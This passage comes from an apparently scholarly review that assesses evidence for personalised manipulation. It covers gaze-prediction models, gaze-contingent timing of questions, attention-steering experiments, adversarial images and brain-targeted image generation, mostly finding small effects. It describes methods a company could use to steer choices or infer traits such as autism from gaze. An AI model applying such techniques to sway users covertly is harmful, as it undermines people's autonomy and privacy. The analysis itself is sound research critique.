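This method only works for people whose gaze was in the training data. EyeFormer can take on a new viewer, but it needs 50 of that person's scanpaths and further training. Collecting gaze data is slow (each participant in one widely used search dataset spent 10 to 12 hours in a laboratory), so researchers have looked for ways to use less of it. In *Few-shot Personalized Saliency Prediction Based on Inter-personnel Gaze Patterns*, Moroto, Maeda and colleagues (2023) filled the gaps in one person's data with other people's and carefully selected the images to show each new person.

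Xue, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot Personalized Scanpath Prediction*, trained a separate network, SE-Net, to compute an embedding directly from a scanpath. In training, SE-Net receives two scanpaths from one viewer and a third from another, and learns to give the first two similar embeddings and the third a different one. For a new viewer, it averages the embeddings of their scanpaths on one, five or ten images, which takes under four seconds and needs no retraining. Ten images gave only slightly better predictions than one.

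### The size of the individual gain

The table gives the main comparison for each of these models and for DeepGaze3.5-VL, a newer model. ScanMatch measures how well two scanpaths agree in the position, order and duration of their fixations, and a higher score is better. OSIE is a set of 700 photographs of everyday scenes, with gaze recordings from 15 people.

| Model | Viewers | Gaze data from each person | Comparison | Result |
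|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeFormer | 53 in training, 9 in testing | 50 scanpaths | Adapted to the right viewer or to another viewer | Distance of 4.058 against 4.152 (lower is better) |
| Individualized Scanpath Prediction, on OSIE | 15 | Hundreds of scanpaths | Personalised or general model | ScanMatch of 0.390 against 0.372 |
| SE-Net, on OSIE | 10 in training, 5 in testing | 1 to 10 scanpaths | The viewer's own embedding or another viewer's | ScanMatch of 0.376 against 0.361 |
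| DeepGaze3.5-VL | 15 | About 1,000 scanpaths on record | With or without the viewer's label | 0.09 bits per fixation better |

EyeFormer's errors were about 2% smaller when the researchers adapted it to the right viewer than when they adapted it to the wrong one. This test used posters, web pages and app screens, so it is the closest of the four to a shop's website. The 2% probably overstates the gain from modelling the individual, because a model of the wrong person can be worse than a model of the average person. EyeFormer's population version had an average distance of 4.069, almost the same as the 4.058 for the right viewer. The two figures may cover different sets of viewers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that any gain is small.

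SE-Net's 4% difference also comes from swapping one viewer's embedding for another's. Xue and colleagues report a 5.9% improvement on OSIE over other methods of adapting to a new person from little data, but this doesn't show how much better SE-Net is than a good population model.

Chen and colleagues made the right comparison by testing two models with and without personalisation. On OSIE, personalisation raised one model's ScanMatch score by about 5% and the other's by about 1%. Different people's scanpaths on OSIE agree with one another at about 0.39. A personalised prediction of a viewer's scanpath is therefore about as close to the real one as another viewer's scanpath would be.

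A further test measured how often a prediction made for one viewer matched that viewer's real scanpath more closely than anyone else's. With 15 viewers, guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. The general model was right 7.0% of the time and the personalised one 12.7%, a clear improvement but still wrong about seven times out of eight. SE-Net did worse with viewers who were not in its training data, identifying the right one of five 22.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

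Personalised models are much better at predicting someone's habits over many images. Using a dataset with 39 viewers, Chen and colleagues ranked the viewers by how much they looked at people, at objects and at the background. The personalised models' rankings correlated with the real ones at between 0.57 and 0.72, while the general models' rankings showed no reliable correlation. If a company shows Tom hundreds of pages, a small advantage on each one could add up, even if some predictions are wrong. This assumes that his habits carry over from photographs to shopping.

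The embeddings can also reveal information unrelated to layout. Twenty of those 39 viewers were autistic. The scanpath models had no information about diagnoses, but a simple classifier trained on one model's embeddings identified who was autistic with 82% accuracy. The sample is small, so the exact figure could easily change.

### A cleaner measurement

*DeepGaze3.5-VL* (Agrawal, Bethge and Kümmerer, 2026) argues that scores such as ScanMatch are a poor way to compare models. These scores reward a model for predicting an average path and penalise it for representing how much gaze varies. They also depend on arbitrary choices. Two versions of one such score, which differed only in how they divided the image, ranked different models first.

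DeepGaze3.5-VL is a vision-language model, a type of AI model that processes both images and text, which the researchers adapted to write out fixations as pairs of coordinates. They judged it by information gain, which compares the probability that the model gave to each real fixation with the probability from a simple baseline that knows only that people tend to look near the centre:

information gain = average of log₂(model's probability ÷ baseline's probability)

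On photographs viewed by 15 people, the model gained 2.18 bits per fixation over the baseline, which means it typically gave the true location about 4.5 times as much probability. An older specialised model, DeepGaze III, gained 1.49 bits even after the researchers gave it a larger image encoder.

The researchers personalised the model by adding a label for the viewer to its written instructions. In a tenth of the training examples they replaced the label with "unknown", so the same model could also make predictions for an unspecified viewer. Comparing predictions with and without the viewer's label is very close to the comparison that the argument for concern requires. Knowing the viewer improved predictions by 0.09 bits, about 5% of the total gain, which means the model put roughly 6% more probability on the right spot.

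Results varied widely between images, which the average doesn't show. The predictions for different viewers were almost identical when a picture had one dominant object, but diverged in cluttered scenes with several eye-catching things. A crowded page of offers would therefore probably leave more scope for exploiting Ana's individual habits than a plain one.

Other information can improve predictions much more than the viewer's identity does. People searching for a named object were far more predictable than people looking freely at the same photographs (3.27 bits against 2.15). Some of that difference arises because people behave more alike when they search, so telling the model the target doesn't account for all of it. Still, knowing what Ana typed into the search box may help a shop predict where she will look more than a record of her past gaze would.

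Knowing where a viewer has just looked also helps a model predict where they will look next. A version of DeepGaze3.5-VL that couldn't use the order of fixations started at about 2.7 bits but fell to about 0.25 by the twelfth fixation, whereas the full version, which had the viewer's real fixations up to that point, stayed fairly steady. In Abawi and colleagues' study of videos of social scenes, one shared model that received each viewer's recent fixations did at least as well as separate models trained for each viewer. Following someone's eyes live may therefore be more useful than storing a profile of their habits, though it requires an eye tracker running at the time.

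All these datasets are tiny compared with what a large company could collect, and the gain might grow with more viewers. In one of Xue and colleagues' tests, predictions for two new people improved as the number of training viewers rose from 3 to 10, then barely changed at 13. That plateau is weak evidence about what would happen with a million viewers, because the test involved only 15 people.

### Simulating gaze from a written profile

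A company may know a customer's age and interests but have no data on their gaze. *Persona Lenses* (Shin, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can use details like these to simulate where someone would look.

Shin started with 30 invented people and wrote two versions of each, one who loved a subject such as sport and one who hated it. A model received a description of the person and a screenshot of a web page with numbered elements, then predicted which elements the person would look at and for how long. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, predicted that the sports lover would spend 7.6 percentage points more of their time on the sports section than the sports hater would. The difference was 19.1 points with a 9-billion-parameter model and 29.6 with a 32-billion-parameter one.

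When a model wrote a note about the person's likely interests before simulating their gaze, the difference widened by another 11 to 29 points. But the note also changed the simulated gaze in 12 of 15 tests of attributes that should have had little or no effect, such as knitting or a sleep schedule. In the two smaller models, the note made the simulated scanpaths less like those of real viewers.

No public dataset links gaze to personas like these, so Shin could compare the models only with one another. The largest model may be the best at predicting where a sports fan looks, or it may just exaggerate the persona's effect more. Real sports fans and sports haters might differ by 30 points or by 5. How much a written profile improves predictions for one person is therefore unknown, although this method would be the easiest to use on a large scale because it needs no eye tracker.

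### Rearranging a page for one viewer

Jiang and colleagues also used EyeFormer to redesign pages. A designer chooses the three most important elements and the order in which people should look at them. An optimiser then moves and resizes the elements, keeps only layouts for which EyeFormer predicts that order, and selects the one predicted to hold the viewer's gaze on the three elements longest. The researchers produced one layout for the average viewer and a separate one for each of 62 people.

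For the first design, EyeFormer predicted that 56 of the 62 people would follow the desired order on the shared layout, and that all 62 would on their personal layouts. Predicted viewing time for the three elements rose from 1.29 to 1.86 seconds, a 44% increase. For the second design, the predicted number of people following the order rose from 46 to 61, and predicted viewing time rose by 16%.

These effects are much larger than the 2% difference in prediction error would suggest. There is good reason to distrust them, because EyeFormer both guided the choice of layouts and supplied the gaze data used to judge them, so nobody looked at the rearranged pages. An optimiser that searches many layouts for the highest predicted score will tend to find some whose score is too high. A fair test would show real people their personal layout, the shared layout and a layout made for somebody else, and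 record their eye movements each time. The test would also need each person's gaze data, which the researchers suggest collecting by webcam with permission, through a calibration session or indirectly from mouse movements.

Even if the personal layouts did hold people's gaze for 44% longer, this would not show that they changed anyone's choice, since the researchers didn't ask anyone to buy or choose anything. It also wouldn't show that people liked the chosen elements more. In *Contextual decoupling in color preference* (2026), a study of colour schemes for shared workshops, some of the most eye-catching designs drew a lot of gaze but did not get correspondingly high ratings for preference or comfort.

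## Experiments that steer gaze to change choices

A layout that keeps people's eyes on one product helps a manipulator only if the extra looking changes what they choose. People tend to choose what they have looked at most, but this doesn't show that looking changes choices, because people also look more at what they already prefer. Experimenters have therefore tried controlling where people look, how long they look or when they have to answer. These interventions shift choices by a few percentage points on average, and they should have less effect when people have a strong preference.

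### A model of looking and choosing

The usual account of how looking could affect choosing is the attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, tested on people choosing between two snacks. In this model, a person gathers evidence about both snacks bit by bit, and evidence builds up faster for the one they are looking at. A running total starts at 0. If it reaches +1 the person takes the left snack, and if it reaches −1 they take the right one. Every millisecond the total changes by one of these amounts:

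looking left: d × (left value − θ × right value) + noise

looking right: d × (θ × left value − right value) + noise

Here d sets the speed, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a snack keeps while the person looks at the other snack. If θ were 1, gaze would make no difference. The best estimate of θ for the whole group was 0.3.

Suppose Tom rates the left snack 5 and the right one 4. Leaving out d and the noise, the total drifts towards the better snack by 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8 units while he looks at it. While he looks at the other, the drift is 0.3 × 5 − 4 = −2.5, which is 2.5 units towards the worse snack. If he spends a share p of his looking time on the better snack, the average drift is

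3.8p − 2.5(1 − p) = 6.3p − 2.5

The average drift is zero when p is about 0.4. If the better snack gets less than about 40% of his gaze, the average drift is towards the worse one.

Tom may still choose the better snack, because the noise is large. At the fitted settings, half a second of looking at the better snack moves the total by 0.38 on average, while the noise typically moves it by about 0.45 in one direction or the other. If the average drift is treated as constant, the chance of choosing the better snack comes to 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−average drift)), which gives these results for Tom's close choice and for a more lopsided one:

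| Share of gaze on the better snack | Chance of choosing it, values 5 and 4 | Chance of choosing it, values 7 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 98% |
| 50% | 66% | 96% |
| 40% | 50% | 93% |
| 30% | 35% | 88% |

When the better snack's share of gaze falls from 50% to 40%, Tom becomes about 15 percentage points less likely to pick it in the close choice, but only 3 points less likely in the lopsided one. With values of 7 and 2, the total drifts slightly towards the better snack even while Tom looks at the worse one (0.3 × 7 − 2 = 0.1), so looking longer at the worse snack can't reverse the drift, and only noise can make him choose it.

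The data came from 39 students who had not eaten for three hours. They rated 70 snacks, made 100 choices between pairs of them in front of an eye tracker, and then ate the snack they had picked in one of those choices. They picked the higher-rated snack 78% of the time, and usually picked the snack they looked at last unless they had rated it much lower. They looked left first 74% of the time, regardless of which snack they had rated higher. Students who looked left first more often also tended to choose the left snack more often. This link may interest web page designers, because a snack's position is unrelated to its taste.

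But these students looked wherever they liked, so their preferences could have guided their eyes. Krajbich and colleagues tried a rival model in which people look longer at a snack as they come to prefer it, and looking has no effect on preference. The model could reproduce the link between looking time and choice only by generating too many fixations. The researchers still acknowledged that their data alone could not establish that looking affects choice.

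### Choosing the moment to ask

In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tested whether a computer could influence people's moral answers just by choosing when to ask for them. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two answers, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". Before each trial, the computer secretly picked one answer at random as the target. Once the participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds in total and at the other answer for at least 250, both answers disappeared and the computer asked for a decision. If this hadn't happened within three seconds, the computer asked anyway.

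The 20 participants chose the target in 58.2% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a follow-up, 21 new participants, who could also answer early, chose it in 55.4% of trials. Nobody reported noticing a connection between their gaze and the timing. The computer gave them no argument and did not change any wording. Pärnamets and colleagues suggested that someone could use the same approach on shoppers, with eyewear that tracks their gaze and shows when to intervene.

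Those percentages exclude trials that timed out, which made up 15.8% of the first experiment and 9.9% of the follow-up. With those trials included, participants chose the target 53.8% of the time in the first experiment and 53.3% in the follow-up. Both results were still statistically significant, but the effect in the first experiment shrank by more than half.

Newell and Le Pelley repeated the experiment in 2018. They found an effect on certain perceptual judgments, but none on moral judgments when they included the timed-out trials. They argued that the original result came from leaving those trials out. *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* (Falandays and Spivey, 2020) describes the dispute and reports a further replication.

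A made-up example shows how leaving out trials could create an effect. Suppose the timing of the question makes no difference, and people always give the answer they favoured from the start. The computer picks its targets at random, so over 100 trials the participant favours the target in 50 and the other answer in 50. But people look longer at the answer they favour, so they are more likely to run out of time when the target is the answer they don't favour:

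| | Looked at the target long enough | Timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Participant favours the target | 45 | 5 |
| Participant favours the other answer | 35 | 15 |

Participants chose the target in 50 of the 100 trials. Dropping the 20 trials that timed out raises the rate to 56% (45 of 80). Picking the target at random makes the comparison fair only if the analysis includes every trial. Medical researchers follow the same rule when they include patients who stopped taking their pills.

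Falandays and Spivey suspected that Newell and Le Pelley had found no effect because their participants, who came from a different population, already had firm opinions on many of the statements. So they first surveyed students and kept 36 moral questions on which opinion split roughly evenly. Another 56 students from the same university then did the experiment. They chose the target in 52.3% of all moral trials. The rate was 20.2% in the 23.6% of moral trials that timed out and 62.7% in the rest.

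Selection explains most of that drop. If the timing had had no effect and the same trials had timed out, excluding them would still have produced a figure of about 59%. Selection alone would therefore account for roughly 9 of the 12.7 percentage points above chance.

The remaining 2.3 points were significant in a simple test on each participant's average, but not in a mixed model, which allows for differences between questions as well as between people (p = 0.087). The mixed model's estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to participants choosing the target about 55% of the time. These results are weak evidence of a small effect, although Falandays and Spivey treat them as support for the original finding. Including the timed-out trials dilutes the effect a little, because the gaze rule was never triggered in them. If the whole 2.3 points came from the other trials, the effect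 there would be about 3 points.

Falandays and Spivey also simulated the task with a simplified version of the attentional drift-diffusion model. With timed-out trials included, the simulated participants chose the target 57.8% of the time when the two options were equally good, and 55.5% when one was worth four times as much as the other. Falandays and Spivey compared the unequal case with their filler questions, which were ordinary yes-or-no questions not selected for uncertainty. They call the match with their data close, but the simulated participants were much easier to steer than the real ones, who chose the target 52.3% of the time on the moral questions and 49% on the fillers.

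Controlling the display is a better way to avoid the selection problem. In the first study of *The Power of Attention* (2018), Ghaffari and Fiedler interrupted 116 people according to where they were looking, which left the selection problem in place. In their second, preregistered study, they showed 100 people the options one at a time, in sequences copied from the gaze of people who had looked freely, so participants' own preferences could not determine what appeared or for how long. Participants were still more likely to choose the option shown last, but guiding attention this way changed only 1.19% of choices and accounted for at most 11.32% of the link between attention and choice. Ghaffari and Fiedler attributed the rest to preferences that people form for themselves and that then direct their gaze.

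### The average over many experiments

*A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2022) combined experiments in which researchers manipulated attention while people chose which of two options they preferred. When researchers gave one option more viewing time, people chose it 54.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 52.3% to 56.0%). When researchers controlled which option people looked at last, the figure was 53.2% (51.8% to 54.7%). Controlling the first look gave 50.7% (49.7% to 51.6%), which chance could easily explain. Studies with positive results seemed somewhat more likely to have been published, and correcting for this made the effects slightly smaller.

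On these figures, the simplest kind of steering, such as using a bright picture to catch Tom's eye first, does little unless the picture also holds his gaze or is the last thing he sees before he decides. In a 2020 conference abstract with the same title, Bhatnagar and Orquin suggested that marketers could show people a product more often while they are deciding, or trigger the choice at a critical moment. The second suggestion closely resembles what Pärnamets and his colleagues did.

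A newer experiment supports the view that attention can affect a choice before a person makes it. Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*, asked 61 people to compare two ponds, shown as circles of flickering dots that represented fish. Half the group chose which pond to fish in, and earned money according to how many fish were at the surface a moment later. The others judged which pond had more fish on average. Just before the ponds appeared, a red dot flashed for 67 milliseconds on the left, right or centre. Participants knew that the dot was uninformative and that they should ignore it.

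In an experiment by Pleskac and colleagues, people looked first towards a flash and then spent longer looking at that side. Moving the flash from one side to the other had the same effect as a difference of about 11 fish when people chose where to fish, and about 8 when they judged the numbers, in ponds that averaged between 110 and 150 fish. The flash came before the options, so people can't have looked towards it because they had already decided. The researchers interpret the extra 3 fish as evidence that attention makes an option seem more valuable as well as easier to see. However, they did not register their plan in advance, and the choice was artificial. Experiments on first looks usually find little effect, and the longer looking may explain why this cue worked.

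### Looking after deciding

In ordinary choices, people do some of their looking too late for it to influence the choice. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg and colleagues, eLife, 2026) reanalysed six earlier food-choice studies, including the one by Krajbich and colleagues. It tested two predictions of the attentional drift-diffusion model, and both failed.

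The first follows from the arithmetic of Tom's snacks. When his eyes move from the worse snack to the better one, the drift changes by

(1 − θ) × (left value + right value)

This is 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 for snacks worth 5 and 4, but 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for snacks worth 2 and 1. The last look should therefore predict the choice more strongly when people like both snacks a lot. In the four datasets that allowed this test, the link stayed about the same or became weaker.

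The second prediction concerns people who choose the snack they had rated lower. If looking influences choice, they should have spent unusually long looking at that snack, because the extra attention would help explain why they chose it. But people's looking favoured the chosen snack by about the same amount whether or not the choice agreed with their ratings. Noise in the ratings weakens this test, because some choices that went against the ratings may have been what the person really wanted.

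Zylberberg and colleagues proposed a post-decision gaze model, in which looking has no influence on the choice. The person first decides between the two snacks in their head. About a third of a second later, on average, their eyes move to the chosen snack and stay there, usually before they press the key. The eye tracker therefore tends to record a last look at the chosen snack, although the decision came first. Pleskac and colleagues make a similar point about hands. People who choose by reaching for an item move their hand towards it just before they take it, but this doesn't suggest that reaching makes them want it.

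The researchers fitted this model only to people's choices and response times, but it still reproduced how often the last look landed on the chosen snack and passed both tests that the attentional model had failed. It also predicted that people would become even more likely to look at the chosen snack just after pressing the key, which is what the recordings showed.

But the model doesn't explain all of the data. Total looking time was a better predictor of real choices than the model implies. When people looked back and forth only once or twice, a longer first look made them more likely to choose the snack they had seen first. The model cannot produce this effect, because it allows no connection between gaze and choice until the person has decided. Either early looking influences the choice, or people already look longer at the snack they are starting to prefer. Combining the two models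 didn't solve the problem, since the combination still wrongly predicted more looking at the chosen snack when a choice contradicted the ratings. The third of a second for an eye movement is also rather long, given that the delay is about a tenth of a second in monkeys trained to answer simple visual questions with their eyes.

Brain recordings provide some evidence that gaze influences a decision before it is made. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports that looking at an option amplified signals of its accumulated value in a frontal region involved in preparing actions. This fits the attentional model better than a model in which gaze only follows the decision.

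Looks that come after a decision may explain why people in experiments are so much harder to influence than the fitted model implies. If two snacks are both worth 5 and one gets 60% of the gaze, the model with θ at 0.3 predicts that people will choose that one about 67% of the time. In experiments that lengthen the viewing time of one option, people choose it 54.1% of the time on average. The comparison is rough, because those experiments varied in how unevenly they divided the time. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that the model exaggerates the effect of looking because it counts looks that follow a decision as part of its cause. A company that estimated its power over customers by matching gaze records with purchases would make the same mistake.

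### A million close choices

Suppose a million people each choose between two products they like about equally. Normally, about 500,000 choose each one. If a company gives its preferred product more viewing time and gets the average effect, 541,000 people choose it, which is 41,000 extra sales (confidence interval 23,000 to 60,000). If each of those sales brings in an extra £1 of profit, the company earns £41,000 more, while each customer gets something they like about as much as the alternative.

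Most purchases are not that close. If only a tenth of the million people were nearly indifferent, and the rest could not be influenced, the gain would fall to 4,100 sales. The rest might be influenced slightly, as the table shows for choices between snacks worth 7 and 2. An effect of 4.1 points can still matter where many people are undecided and someone else has a large stake in the combined result, as in a close election. But laboratory choices between two snacks are weak evidence about votes, which people usually have weeks to think over.

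Ana's coffee subscription differs from most of these experiments, which made sure that people saw both options and measured how the balance of attention between them affected the choice. The shop's plan depends on Ana altogether missing a price that would have made her decline. Hiding a decisive fact could change far more than 4% of choices, even among people with strong preferences, because they would be applying those preferences to the wrong facts. In a related study of how people respond to unfairness, Civai, Capraro and Polonio found that people who prefer to look at what the offender gained behaved differently when they were shown what the victim had been left with.

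The experiments also differ in how much they interfere with people's reasoning. In *Dynamic attribute activation explains gaze biases in choice*, Yang and Bhatia recorded people's gaze while they thought aloud, and found evidence that looking at an option affects preference by bringing its attributes to mind. Someone who looks longer at a snack and remembers how good it tastes has considered a real reason for choosing it, although they may have given the other snack less thought. Cutting off someone's deliberation when their gaze reaches the target answer gives them no reason to choose it. This method is the clearer example of interference, and its results on moral questions are more disputed.

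None of these methods requires a model of an individual. A company can show one product for longer to everybody, and it can time a question to someone's gaze with a live eye tracker, without any record of their habits. An individual model might help a company find the people whose choices are most swayed by gaze. When Krajbich and colleagues fitted their model to each student separately, θ averaged 0.52 but varied widely (standard deviation 0.3). If those differences are real and lasting, a company could concentrate on customers with a low θ, whom gaze sways most. But the differences might instead reflect noise in the estimates, or how quickly people look at what they have already chosen. To find out, researchers could estimate each person's θ from one set of choices, steer their gaze in a later set, and see whether the people with the lowest values change their choices most.

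## Experiments that use a model of a person to alter perception or choice

The gaze experiments did not change the options themselves. Other experiments have used a model to alter a picture, or the rewards a person receives, so that the person reports or chooses something different. The effects have ranged from two percentage points to well over half of people's answers. The largest came from models that were not fitted to a particular person, and fitting a model to one person has added only a little so far.

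### Messages below awareness

The oldest version of this worry concerns messages too brief to notice, and European law still uses the phrase "subliminal techniques". In 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher from New Jersey, claimed that flashing messages about popcorn and Coca-Cola during films had raised a cinema's sales of them by 57.1% and 18.1% respectively. According to *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, a 2015 study of subliminal advertising, Vicary later admitted to inventing the data. *Subliminal Priming*, a 2018 review, still presents his figures as the results of a real experiment, and the 2015 study cites a survey in which 62% of American adults believed that subliminal messages constantly bombard them.

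Later experiments did find an effect. In 2006, Karremans and colleagues asked people to watch rows of capital Bs and count how often a different letter appeared. The name "Lipton Ice" flashed up during the task without people noticing, according to *Out-of-context and out-of-scope*, a paper on language models that draws a parallel with this study. The flashed name made people more likely to choose that drink, but only if they were already thirsty.

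Other studies have given mixed results. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* found that the effect depends on how much a person seeks out intense experiences. It also reports an average correlation of about 0.06 across earlier studies. For two equally popular drinks, that is roughly the difference between 47% and 53% of people choosing the advertised one. Experimenters also have to show that nobody saw the message, which *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* calls a major challenge. The experiments with the red line showed that people's denials are weak proof that they saw nothing.

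At best, then, hidden messages seem to influence how people satisfy a want they already have. A company that could predict who is thirsty might use the technique more effectively, but it could also show those people an ordinary advertisement.

### Changing what people see in a picture

Tiny changes to the pixels of a photograph can make a neural network that recognises images label an elephant as a clock, while a person still sees an elephant, perhaps with some noise. Researchers find these changes by calculating which small adjustments would make the network more confident in the wrong label. They call the altered photographs adversarial images.

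In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether small image changes that mislead neural networks also influence people. In their first experiment, 38 people saw a picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a flickering pattern, and said which of two things it showed, such as a cat or a dog. Some pictures contained a change that favoured the wrong answer. Others contained the same change turned upside down, which keeps the amount of noise but spoils its effect on a network. People made more errors with the first kind, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Some of this difference may have arisen because the change covered up useful details. In a cat-and-dog version with no time limit, the error rate was still 13.5% with the first kind, compared with 8.9% with the second.

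Three further experiments, with almost 400 people in each, let participants look for as long as they liked. They saw two versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a named object, such as a cat. Neither answer was right, because the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette. The limit on how much any pixel could change ranged from 2 to 16 steps on a 255-step scale, depending on the condition. On average, people showed a preference of about 3 to 7 percentage points for the version that the networks scored higher. In one experiment, with the smallest changes, people chose that version 52% of the time, while a network that the researchers had not used to make the images selected it 85.3% of the time.

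When participants had to name a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 steps. The changes only influenced comparisons in which people had almost no other basis for choosing. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that a weak effect could still matter if a program applied it automatically on a very large scale. But they point out that making a politician's photograph look slightly more like a cat is different from making the politician seem trustworthy, and nobody in their experiments judged trustworthiness.

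The form of the question also strongly affects the results. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) examined earlier claims that people can see what a network sees in adversarial images. Agreement between people and networks fell to nearly chance when the researchers controlled which images and answer options people saw. The remaining agreement looked like educated guessing from features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues partly addressed this objection by asking different questions about the same pair of images. People's choices changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the cleaner picture.

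Stronger changes to images, guided by a different kind of network, have much larger effects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used networks trained partly on adversarial images, which makes their classifications harder to change. A change that still alters such a network's classification tends to be meaningful to people as well. It might give a dog's muzzle the outline of a beak.

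Online participants saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and chose one of nine animal categories. With the strongest changes in the range the study focused on, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers tried to make people choose a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size made using an ordinary network had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference to how often people chose a different animal from the original, though even 0.8 seconds is brief.

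A change of this size, spread evenly over a picture, would shift every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255, which is more than Veerabadran and colleagues allowed for any pixel in their untimed experiments. People who call the altered dog a bird are also responding to something birdlike that is now in the picture, and a photo editor could get the same answer by pasting in a bird. A change that people overlook but that still strongly affects what they report would be more troubling. In these studies, large effects came from changes that put something new in view, and the subtle changes had only small effects.

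### Fitting the model to one person

The networks in those studies learned from labelled photographs, and everyone could see the same images. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, added a model of each participant. They mainly used handwritten digits, because a badly formed 3 can look like a 5 to one person but not to another.

The researchers first generated 20,000 images of ambiguous digits. Some were designed to leave one network undecided between two digits, and others to make two networks confidently disagree. An image generator trained on real handwriting kept the images looking like digits. Then 400 people labelled 500 images each, choosing a digit from 0 to 9 with no time limit. The researchers excluded 154 people who did badly on check questions, which left 116,715 judgments from 246 people, or about six per image.

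A network trained only on ordinary handwriting predicted these judgments poorly. Further training on everybody's answers raised its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Training it again with extra weight on one person's answers added about 5 points on held-out judgments from that person. The personal model beat the group model for 241 of the 246 people. Most of the improvement came on the images that people disagreed about most. In a smaller test with generated pictures of animals, the personal training added only about 2 points.

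The argument for concern depends on this comparison, which shows a modest but consistent gain from modeling the individual. Some of that gain may not reflect perception, though, because participants could not answer "not sure". If a participant presses 7 whenever they are in doubt, a model can learn that habit without learning anything about how the digit looks to them.

Wei and colleagues then tried to make pairs of people disagree. Eighteen people came to the laboratory in groups of three, which gave 18 possible pairs. Each person labelled about 500 images, and the researchers fitted a model to each of them. For every pair, they generated about 180 new images that one person's model labelled as one digit and the other person's model as another. Suppose they wanted Maya to answer 3 and Tom to answer 7. They would classify the answers like this:

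| Maya's answer | Tom's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Success, in the intended direction |
| 7 | 3 | Success, in the reverse direction |
| 3 | 3 | Bias towards one digit |
| 7 | 7 | Bias towards one digit |
| Any other combination | | Failure |

Pairs gave different answers about 3 percentage points more often for the tailored images than for the first-round images. When their answers differed, the difference was in the intended direction about 12 percentage points more often.

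The 12-point rise is the better evidence of individual prediction. A model of the average viewer can find a digit that divides people, but it can't predict which of two people will answer 3, so about half of the splits should go each way. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 first-round images split a pair, ten in each direction. With both gains, tailoring would raise the splits to 23, about 14 of them in the intended direction, so the researchers would get the pair of answers they wanted about four more times per 100 images.

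Even this may overstate what the personal models contributed, because the first-round images came from the general collection. The new images could have split people more often simply because they were better made. A stricter test would have shown Maya and Tom some images designed for two other people.

### Images designed for one person's brain

Other researchers try to change brain activity rather than what people report. They use encoding models, which predict a person's brain activity from what they see or hear. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a system that alters an image until an encoding model predicts the desired response in a chosen part of the brain. The paper reports predictions about personalised images and a scanner experiment with images that were not personalised. Whether brain activity predicts what an audience will do is a separate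 question for neuromarketing.

The predictions are based on existing brain scans of eight people, who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. For each person, the system altered 1,000 starting images to produce the strongest predicted response in a given brain region, such as one that responds to faces. A separately trained model of the same person then selected the best 50. In all six regions the researchers examined, the images made for one person resembled one another more than they resembled images made for other people. For the face region, two people's top images featured young children, while another's mostly showed groups of adults.

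These differences partly matched differences in the natural photographs that the models ranked highest for each person, most clearly in the regions that respond to faces and bodies. When the researchers ranked the photographs by measured brain responses instead, the match was statistically reliable only for the face region. The researchers did not scan the eight people again to measure their responses to the images made for them. A separate model checked the images, but it had learned from the same scans as the model that guided their design, so the two could share some errors.

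The researchers cite their own earlier work, in which people actually viewed tailored images. In some visual regions of the brain, images made for an individual produced stronger responses than images made for the average person or for somebody else. This is direct evidence that tailoring images to an individual can strengthen that person's brain response, but a stronger response in the visual cortex is very different from a changed belief.

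The new scanner experiment targeted the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is central to emotion and to conditions such as anxiety. The researchers averaged the eight people's models, hoping the predictions would hold for other people. Starting from photographs with a predicted response near zero, they made 65 images meant to raise amygdala activity and 65 meant to lower it. Six new participants viewed these images, the neutral photographs, and natural photographs with very high or very low predicted responses.

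The images designed to raise activity, mostly of faces with strong expressions, produced higher activity than the neutral photographs but not higher than the natural photographs with the highest predicted activity. The images designed to lower activity, mostly of buildings and vehicles, did not reliably produce lower activity than the neutral photographs, whereas the natural photographs with the lowest predicted activity did. A company with a large photo library and a population model could therefore have raised or lowered activity at least as well without generating any images.

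*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of design to two-second videos. The videos raise predicted activity in brain regions that respond to motion and social interaction, but these results are also predictions, and the researchers left testing them to later scanner experiments.

### Steering players in simple games

The clearest evidence that a learned model can change people's choices comes from a study that used no pictures. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) looked for weaknesses in the way people learn from experience. They trained a neural network to predict a player's next move in a game from what had happened so far, using records of people playing it. They then trained a second program against this simulated player until it became good at pushing the player towards a goal, and tested the program on real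 people.

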